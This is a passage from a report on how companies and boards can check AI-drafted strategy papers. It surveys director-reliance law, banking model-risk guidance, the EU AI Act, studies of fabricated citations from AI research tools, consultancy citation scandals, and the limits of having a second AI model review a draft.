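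A director who consults only a chatbot is in a weaker position. The chatbot is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and it is hard to read "any other person" in section 141(e) as including software. It is also hard to treat the AI system's supplier as that person, although the company may well have selected the supplier with care, because the supplier did not present an opinion on this acquisition. The supplier probably does not know about the acquisition, and its terms of service are likely to disclaim responsibility for whether the answers are right.

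The argument for extending the protection to AI systems is that legislators wanted directors to use expertise they lacked without fear of being sued. Csaszar and colleagues found that one model was better than trained investors at predicting which of a small set of projects would attract money. If an AI system is the better predictor, a rule that protects reliance on the investors but not on the system encourages directors to use the worse source. This should trouble a lawmaker who cares only about the quality of decisions.

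Accuracy may not be the only reason for trusting an adviser. A director can question a human expert, who has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, and who can be sued for negligence. None of this is true of a chatbot. Whether the law should protect directors who rely on one therefore depends on whether it protects reliance because advisers tend to be right or because someone can be held responsible when they are wrong. The current wording fits the second view better. Legislators could change it, for instance by protecting reliance on systems whose error rates have been independently measured.

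Courts have had few chances to settle this point. The 2026 Delaware judgment against the games company Krafton, whose chief executive had consulted ChatGPT during a takeover dispute, concerned breach of contract, not section 141(e). Losing the protection would not by itself make a director liable, because a shareholder would still have to prove gross negligence in Delaware, or a lack of reasonable care in Britain or Australia. A director who used a chatbot to find questions for management would probably not be found liable. Some lawyers think a director who refuses to let the company use AI at all might one day be found to have neglected its interests.

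### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and their supervisors worry about models that are wrong. This concern long predates generative AI and led to the idea of effective challenge. The original American guidance, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

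Effective challenge, as the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies define it, is critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and get it changed where necessary. The people doing it need to meet three conditions:

- They have the expertise to make a critical and objective challenge.
- They are independent enough to stay objective.
- They have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

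All three conditions also make sense for a board paper. A junior risk analyst with no connection to the deal might spot the termination clause, but lacks standing if the executive sponsor can ignore the objection. The head of the strategy team has standing but is not independent. An outside director from another industry may have both standing and independence but not know what a change-of-ownership clause usually looks like.

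The old test, in SR 11-7, was slightly different: Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, lists its elements as "incentives, competence, and influence". SR 11-7 also discussed reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge developers in some detail. The new text still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them, but contains far less on how to avoid such conflicts.

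This change reflects the position in SR 26-2 that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how the bank's risk function is organised. This position has considerable merit, since reviewers in separate departments can still make the same mistakes. But an outsider can easily inspect an organisation chart, whereas rigour has to be measured, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. A bank could weaken the separation between authors and reviewers and call its reviews rigorous without having measured how many errors they catch.

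Several other parts of the guidance carry over well to board papers. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but when the business need is urgent they may go ahead if they pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and consider limits on its use. The same approach would be sensible for a valuation redone the night before a board meeting. The agencies also want banks to consider risk across all their models together, including reliance on common data, assumptions or methods that could make several models fail at once. This is the same problem as correlated errors among reviewers. When a supplier will not reveal its product's code or data, the agencies still recommend validating the product and continuing to compare its outputs with real outcomes.

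The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The threshold in the earlier guidance was $1 billion, according to Orrick.

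An AI-drafted strategy paper falls outside the guidance for two reasons. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and seems to exclude most prose. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks' general risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. If a bank's paper quotes expected losses from a conventional credit model, the guidance covers that model but not the AI system that copied the figure into the paper.

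A bank that voluntarily applied SR 26-2 to its AI systems would still have verified only part of what its board needs. Validation checks whether a model generally performs as expected. A system that reads 99 out of 100 contracts correctly could pass validation and still misread the one that matters to an acquisition. Validation makes such errors rarer, but someone still has to check the paper that goes to the board.

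### What American regulators have done about the gap

When the agencies issued the guidance, the OCC announced that all three planned to publish a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must meanwhile sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged part of the problem in a speech published on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to the ABA Banking Journal, she said that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks to guide their use of AI and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

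The OCC issued the framework for its examiners on its own on 4 November. The term "super intelligence" in the title refers to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, and follows an executive order of that autumn (OCC, 2026). The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It has sixteen components, including testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge.

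The OCC's main principle is that controls, including direct human oversight and independent validation, could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That comparison is fair for payments, but a bank could wrongly conclude from it that all internal drafting is low-risk. Internal drafting includes the paper on which the board decides whether to buy another bank. Judged by the consequences of an error, as the OCC proposes, that use should rank among the riskiest, even though the AI system makes no payments.

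*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the framework's two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. The first suits board papers, since there is time to read them before the meeting. Neither kind requires the reviewer to be independent of the author or to open the sources. For example, the OCC prepared its own document with AI assistance and states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, but it does not say whether that person also wrote the prompts or what the review found.

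Morrison Foerster stress that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Banks can learn from it what an examiner may ask about, which can matter a good deal. State regulators have taken a similar approach. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

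*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks about advanced AI. The reported questions are about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over autonomous systems. A bank could answer all of them well even if nobody checks the citations in its board papers.

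### Financial supervisors elsewhere

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, defines a model more broadly than the US guidance SR 26-2 does. Its statement SS1/23 covers methods with qualitative inputs or outputs as well as those that produce numbers, and it does not exclude generative AI. An AI system that writes credit risk assessments could therefore fall under the PRA's principles but not under SR 26-2. One of the five principles is independent validation, with continuing and effective challenge to how a bank develops and uses its models. The statement applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders are exempt.

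Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in the definition of a model in its guideline E-23. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. OSFI asks for review independent of model development and for controls proportionate to each model's risk. Firms have until 1 May 2027 to prepare.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines specifically for AI instead of extending rules made for statistical models. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. MAS would expect firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate how much each matters, and apply testing and human oversight in proportion. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once MAS issued the final version.

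Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, relies on general standards that have legal force. CPS 220 requires banks and insurers to have an operationally independent risk management function, and to have competent, independent people review the whole risk framework at least every three years. CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires effective controls over operational risks, which would include errors caused by an AI tool. A firm that let AI output reach its board unchecked might break these standards if the practice was serious and widespread. A single bad board paper would be much less likely to, because both standards concern how a firm manages risk overall.

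The Canadian and British texts are the most useful templates for a company outside banking that is writing its own policy. They cover AI, or at least do not exclude it, and a manufacturer could adopt their independence provisions with few changes. Like SR 26-2, though, they were written for systems that a firm uses repeatedly, whereas a strategy paper is usually written once.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any company statute to regulating how people check AI output. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,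 training and authority. These requirements resemble the American conditions for effective challenge but don't include independence.

A much stricter rule applies to high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. The user generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators did not write a similar requirement for business analysis.

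Most strategy papers fall outside even the general oversight rules, because the Act defines high risk by the AI system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and the management of workers, access to education, credit scoring of individuals, life and health insurance pricing, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. It does not include helping a board decide whether to buy a supplier, however much money is involved. But if the strategy team used an AI system to rank the supplier's employees and recommend whom to dismiss after the purchase, that part of the work would probably count as high-risk.

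The rules on these listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 14 will therefore not apply to a European company's use of AI in redundancy decisions until December 2027, though employment and data protection law already apply.

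### Voluntary standards and governance codes

The most specific guidance on AI output is voluntary. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI risk framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement suggests that organisations review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during monitoring. The general framework recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Together these would cover fabricated citations and part of the independence problem. But NIST suggests the citation check as a way to measure a system's risk, so a company could follow it by checking a sample of outputs and never check the acquisition paper.

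ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. A company seeking certification needs an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits by impartial auditors and regular reviews by top management. An outside body can then certify that the management system meets the standard. Certification does not cover the accuracy of individual documents, so a board should not accept it as evidence that someone has checked a document's figures.

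COSO, an American committee of accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that many companies use for internal control. The 2013 version calls for relevant, good-quality information, separation of incompatible duties and evaluations of whether controls work, but has no rule about AI output. An internal auditor could reasonably cite the separation of duties against a strategy team that drafts a paper with AI and also approves the only check on it.

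Governance codes are even less specific about AI. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of the listed companies it covers must either declare each year whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date or explain why they have not done so. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most companies will make their first declaration in 2027. Boards decide which controls are material. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, mentions new technologies such as AI as a possible subject in its guidance, and in November 2025 it also encouraged boards to report how they govern AI's risks and opportunities. A board can leave checks on AI-assisted papers out of its material controls, but if it includes them, it will have to find out whether they work before it signs the declaration.

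## Checking claims against independent sources

A company that wants more verification than the law requires can start by having someone open the paper's sources and check whether they contain what the paper attributes to them. This takes more patience than expertise, and it catches errors that a careful reading of the paper alone would miss, such as West Midlands Police's citation of a football match that never took place.

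### How to check a claim

In the acquisition example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. List the claims. A checker copies every statement that could be right or wrong into a table, one to a row. Some rows need several checks. The one about the largest customer covers its share of revenue, the end date of its contract and whether it can leave early.
2. Mark the material claims. For each row, the checker asks whether the board would still buy the supplier at this price if the claim were false. It helps if two people do this separately and keep every claim that either of them marks, because one of them may overlook the line about the contract.
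3. Open each cited source. The checker finds the document itself, not a summary or a search result, and confirms that its title, author and date match the citation. A claim without a source goes back to its author.
4. Find the passage. The checker copies the words that support the claim into the table, with their page number. A document on the right subject is not enough. With a contract, the checker also has to read the definitions, the termination clause and any later amendments, since the clause that lets the customer leave may come 40 pages after the end date.
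5. Trace the claim to its origin. If a news article took a market-share figure from a consultancy, which took it from a trade association's survey, the checker goes to the survey.
6. Find a second source that does not derive from the first. For the contract, the best one is the customer, but sellers often forbid contact with customers before a deal. The buyer can then ask the seller to guarantee the claim in the purchase agreement. A guarantee is not evidence, but it moves some of the cost of an error to the seller.

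The checker tests a figure by recalculating it, instead of looking for a passage that supports it. To test whether one customer provides a third of a supplier's revenue, the checker adds up that customer's invoices for the year and divides the total by the supplier's sales for the same year. The calculation has to start from the accounting records, not from the AI system's spreadsheet. Bank statements can be a second source, because they do not depend on what the supplier's staff entered in the ledger.

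The reviewer marks each row as supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to check. Without the last label, a busy reviewer may pass a claim whose source is a paywalled report or a missing appendix.

### Which claims to check

Checking all 200 claims in the acquisition paper this way would take more than 33 hours, assuming ten minutes per claim. Checking a random sample of 30 would take five hours, so sampling is a tempting shortcut.

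The sample has about an 81 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten false claims. The chance that the first false claim falls outside the sample is 170 in 200. If it does, the chance that the second also falls outside is 169 in 199, and so on down to 161 in 191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.19, which is the chance that the sample misses all ten.

The board mainly needs to know about a false claim that would change its decision. If an analysis makes 200 claims and one of them is false in this way, a random sample of 30 has only a 15 percent chance of including it. A checker would have to sample 180 claims to have a 90 percent chance.

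If the sample contains an error, the company can check all the remaining claims, which raises the chance of finding the decisive one to 81 percent. The chance is this high only because the paper also contains nine harmless errors, any of which would trigger the full check. If the strategy team had already corrected those nine, the chance would fall back to 15 percent, so relying on a sample would be riskier with the corrected paper. A sample without errors is also weak evidence that a paper is sound. Even if 17 of the 200 claims were false, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about once in 18 tries.

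Material claims therefore need checking in full. If the team marks 40 of the 200 as material, checking them takes less than seven hours on the same assumption. Sampling the remaining 160 is still useful for estimating how careless the drafting was, but it gives little protection against a mistake in the marking. If nobody recognised the contract line as material, a sample of 30 from the remaining claims would include it only 19 percent of the time. An extra hour is better spent deciding what is material than enlarging the sample.

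### How often AI citations fail

Many AI systems now offer a "deep research" mode that searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. Several studies from 2026 measured how often those citations fail, and the first thing to check is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the answers of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to 100 research questions. A program requested every linked page. If a page failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no old copy, the program counted the link as invented.

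On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0 percent of its links, and Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3 percent. Between 5 and 18 percent of links failed to load for any reason. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight systems that ran a simpler search. But OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent, so long reports need not contain many invented links. In a larger test of 168,021 links from three models, business had the lowest share of broken links among 32 fields, at 5.4 percent.

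These rates are approximate because the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never captured counts as invented. The paper also shows why recalculating figures is worthwhile. Its abstract reports 53,090 links for the first test, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may include links from systems that the researchers later left out.

A link can work even if the page it leads to does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC in the United States tested whether cited pages support the sentences that cite them. They had 14 models write cited answers to 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

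For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant. But the judge found support for only 39 to 77 percent of the cited facts, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best and GPT-5 Mini worst. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of why checking links is not enough, since practically all its links worked but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

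An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the matter uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. The study therefore shows that someone who opened the cited pages would often have had to look elsewhere for evidence, and a checker's schedule should allow time for that. It does not show that half of what GPT-5.4 wrote was wrong.

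Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. They measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 42 percentage points on average between the shortest and the longest searches, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent. The researchers think the models had trouble matching facts to sources as the number of sources grew. Answers based on two tool calls may also have contained simpler claims. In either case, a long list of references is no reason to check a report less. But a strategy team should not limit its AI system to two searches, because the system may then never reach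 the customer's contract.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three leading open-source research systems on 20 tasks and checked whether the cited sources supported the sentences that needed a citation. The sources supported 58.7 percent of those sentences in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit. An AI model made these judgments. On 50 sentences that people also assessed, the model agreed with them 76 percent of the time about what, if anything, was wrong.

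The systems failed for different reasons. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages, which makes a claim hard to check but doesn't make it wrong. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors were invented content, and the researchers repeatedly saw it attach a precise, made-up statistic to a real source. A hurried director is most likely to trust a precise number with a reputable reference.

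Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. Each system divides the work among several AI agents, and the agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8 percent of the passages extracted from single documents had a problem, compared with 70.8 percent of the sentences in notes that combined several documents. When the researchers gave AI-Q's final writing stage the extracts instead of the notes, support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent on 50 tasks. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information helped about as much. Both gains are close to the statistical uncertainty, so they may partly be due to chance. The difference between extracts and notes is much larger, so a strategy team can ask for quoted passages from one contract at a time instead of a summary of the whole data room.

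None of these studies used a company's private files, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Hirsch and colleagues also left out tables, which contain many of the figures in board papers. A company that wants to know its own rate will have to check a few hundred of its citations.

### What citation-checking software can do

Software can do part of this checking. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program called urlhealth, which tests whether a link works and whether a web archive has a copy, and let the models correct their citations before they finished. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5 percent of its final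 links did not work.

The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because of paywalls, time-outs or sites that block automated visitors. The researchers examined 600 of these with browser software and found that 89 percent were live or merely blocked. The program cannot identify the rest, so a person still has to open the unclassified links to find them.

More seriously, a model can replace a broken link with a working one to a page that does not support the claim. The experiment did not measure whether pages supported the claims, so its results would look just as good if this had happened often. A company that lets an AI system correct its own links should check the new pages as carefully as the old ones.

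Reports that cite titles and authors instead of links need a different tool. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, also sells Hallucination Check, a tool that searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. The company says the tool is more than 99 percent accurate, according to Fortune (2026). *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero's investigation of a KPMG report, reports that the tool catches 99 in 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot verify online. It would presumably flag every contract in a confidential data room. Rao and colleagues mention a comparable checker, CiteAudit, that was 97 percent accurate on generated test cases but 90 percent accurate on real ones.

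### Errors in consultancies' reports

Large consultancies have the staff and written policies to check their sources, but several have published reports that fail the most basic checks. Deloitte's cases are the most relevant to a board because governments had paid for the work and could have acted on it.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page Deloitte report on its health workforce, released in May 2025. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that do not exist and drew on some of them for conclusions about cost-effectiveness (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One fabricated citation named the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by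 its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It also said it had used AI selectively to support some research citations, but not to write the report.

In Australia, a researcher found that a $290,000 Deloitte report on the welfare system cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte gave the government a partial refund and issued a revised version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The firm said the changes did not affect the findings. Looking up the titles would have exposed the fabricated papers in both countries, and searching the judgment would have exposed the invented quotation.

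Clients have reason to question Deloitte's assurance that the findings were unaffected. If a conclusion still stands without its cited source, either other evidence supports it or the authors never based it on that source. A client can ask which is the case and ask to see any other evidence.

The other three firms mostly published their reports to attract clients. GPTZero made the accusations each time, and it has a commercial interest in finding fabricated citations. Its investigations end by inviting readers to try its product. But its report on KPMG gives a verdict on each of the 45 citations, so readers can check them, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the organisations named in the false examples, including the Swiss bank UBS and London's transport authority, disputed the claims about them.

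KPMG's October 2025 report was about how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero judged five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to a recognisable source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for. It concluded that 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not.

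The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Of the five sources cited accurately, only one fully supported its claim, and two did not support it at all. Of the 28 cited with faulty details, 11 fully supported theirs. A checker who only compared titles would have passed two unsupported claims and rejected 11 fully supported ones.

Opening the sources would have caught the errors quickly. The report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release does not mention AI and came out years before such agents were on sale. A source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentions agents, but they are human employees. KPMG took the report down and began a review. A spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to validate content and verify independent sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled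 with AI hallucinations*.

PwC's errors were harder to spot from the reference list. A later GPTZero investigation, also titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*, examined four reports by PwC Middle East and classed only four citations as fabricated. The bigger problem was citations to real sources that did not contain the claim. One report put the number of public electric vehicle charging points in China at 13 million and cited an International Energy Agency publication that gives 3.58 million. A checker who looked for the number in the cited document would have found the mistake.

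Another of the reports described a PwC method called Citizen Pulse and said four governments used it, including those of Denmark and Saudi Arabia. GPTZero found no evidence of this in the cited sources. A lack of public evidence is weaker grounds for doubt than a contradiction, since governments do not publicly list every consultant's tool they use, and PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under that name. But PwC could have settled the matter before publication by asking its own client teams.

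The *Financial Times* also verified these findings, according to International Accounting Bulletin. PwC told the newspaper that it expects all its people to follow its quality control processes, as quoted in TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. PwC Middle East said it was updating a limited number of citations, The Decoder reports. A corrected citation would not fix the charging-point figure, because the number itself is wrong.

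Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 31 citations across three papers linked to Accenture. The firm blamed human error for the mistakes in one paper, on agriculture, and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. The article adds that the other two were not official Accenture publications. Quoting the article's headline in a board paper would repeat two mistakes. The headline puts all 31 citations in one report, although the article spreads them across three papers. It also calls them fake, although the article describes them as flagged, and GPTZero's software can flag a citation simply because its source is not online.

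A reviewer can expose an invented citation by looking for the source, whether a person or an AI system made it up. Who invented it matters more to a client deciding how many of the firm's other reports to re-examine, because an AI tool used across a department can make the same kind of error in all of them.

These cases cannot show how common such errors are, because GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC reports through an automated search for suspicious citations, not by random selection. For three of the PwC reports, it presented only three bad claims each. The cases do show that a firm's reputation is no substitute for opening the sources it cites. KPMG and PwC both responded by pointing to their existing rules, which had not stopped them from publishing the reports.

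### What checking sources cannot find

Sources that copy one another can mislead even a careful checker. In its report, KPMG wrote that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. A KPMG survey published the same month put the share who call AI a top priority at 71 percent. GPTZero allows that the lower number may have a legitimate explanation, such as different research. Trade publications repeated the 55 percent figure, and chatbots cited the report in their answers. A strategy team looking for confirmation could have found several articles and a chatbot that agreed, all relying on one report that gave its source only as "KPMG research".

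Checkers can look for signs of copying, such as the same unusual number, the same phrasing or an article with no data of its own. Documents in a data room can also share a source. The seller's presentation, its management accounts and its adviser's report may all give 2031 as the end of the customer's contract because three people used the same spreadsheet. The three documents then count as one source, and checkers can confirm the date only by reading the signed contract.

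Reading the sources also will not expose a bad inference, such as the assumption that the supplier's past sales growth will continue. Human or AI reviewers need to examine the reasoning to find such errors.

Checking claims usually misses omissions too, because the checker's table has no row for a subject the paper leaves out. A checker who reads the customer's contract to confirm its end date may still notice a cap on price increases that the paper never mentioned. Searching the contract only for "2031" will confirm the date but miss both the price cap and the termination clause.

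## Review by a second AI model

Besides checking a draft's sources, a company can ask a second AI model what is wrong with the draft. This review takes minutes and covers the arguments as well as the facts, while checking sources takes hours and doesn't test the reasoning. The review's value depends mainly on what material the second model is given and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

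### What each reviewer sees

There are four common arrangements.

| Reviewer | What it sees |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | The draft, the original request and everything else in the conversation, including the summaries behind the draft |
| The same model in a new conversation | Only what the team supplies, usually the draft and sometimes the request |
| A different model | Also only what the team supplies |
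| A panel of models | The same material for each model; a vote or a person then combines their separate verdicts |

These reviewers see the underlying documents only if someone provides them. Without the signed contract, even ten models could all pass the false claim about the customer's contract, whereas a single model that has it is much more likely to catch the error. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were effective at finding planted errors in financial statements when they also had historical data, but struggled to explain the errors and relate them to accounting standards.

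Reviewing a draft in the conversation that produced it is the easiest option, but it has the most evidence against it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated their own faulty code more favourably in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. Adding a word such as "However" after an error made a correction more likely, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

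Starting a new conversation for a review takes little effort, but the measured benefit is modest. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. It scored them by F1, a measure that falls when a reviewer misses errors or raises false alarms. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6 percent, against 21.7 percent for a second review in the original conversation, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1 percent, which is not significantly lower than the score for a new conversation. The clearest lesson is that a team should not ask a chatbot to review its work a second time in the same conversation.

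A model from a different family, meaning a separate line of related models, is usually a better reviewer than one from the same family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions. For each pair of models, they compared the share of all answers that were right with the share of accepted answers that were right. If 70 percent of all answers are right and 80 percent of the accepted ones are, the reviewer adds ten percentage points. Reviewers added most when they checked another family's answers and least when they checked their own. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions tended to resemble theirs.

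Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking answers from other model families but no better at checking their own. One possible reason is that stronger models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors to find in a second pass. In the Qwen3 family, 96 percent of answers contained phrases such as "let me check". Review also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual knowledge, where a checker needs to know much the same things as the author. A second model without access to the sources is therefore likely to be more useful for checking the structure of a valuation than the end date of a contract. Lu and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

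### Why different models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping text and often with similar methods, so a second model from a different developer may make the same errors as the first. The standard evidence is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models. In one part of the study, 71 models answered the same set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

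Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

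A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share p₁ of the errors and the second a share p₂, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer misses 40 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. With a correlation of 0.4, the second part of the formula adds 0.4 × 0.24, or 9.6 percent, so both miss 25.6 percent. Of the ten false claims in the acquisition paper, an average of 2.6 would get past both reviewers instead of 1.6. The second reviewer would catch only 36 percent of the errors the first one missed, although it catches 60 percent of errors overall.

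The formula also shows that a more accurate second reviewer can make up for the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If the second reviewer misses 20 percent instead of 40, and the correlation stays at 0.4, the two reviewers together miss 15.8 percent. That is about as good as using a second reviewer who misses 40 percent but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to cases where two models accept the same false claim. The study tested 15 open models, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, that share was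 slightly higher for mixed pairs. So if a company has measured that one reviewer catches many more errors than another, it should usually prefer the more accurate reviewer, even one from the same family as the drafting model.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is to ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "The customer can leave before 2031" and "The customer cannot leave before 2031". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of their shared errors, depending on the data set. It cannot expose an error when both models consistently accept the false version and reject the true one.

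### How much a panel adds

The same problem limits larger panels. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the effective size of the panel is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine when the correlation is 0 and as one when it is 1. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes how much averaging reduces random error. It is therefore a guide to how much information a panel provides, but it does not predict how many errors the panel will find.

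Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective size of a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to judging whether a source supports a claim. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so the panel's effective size was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

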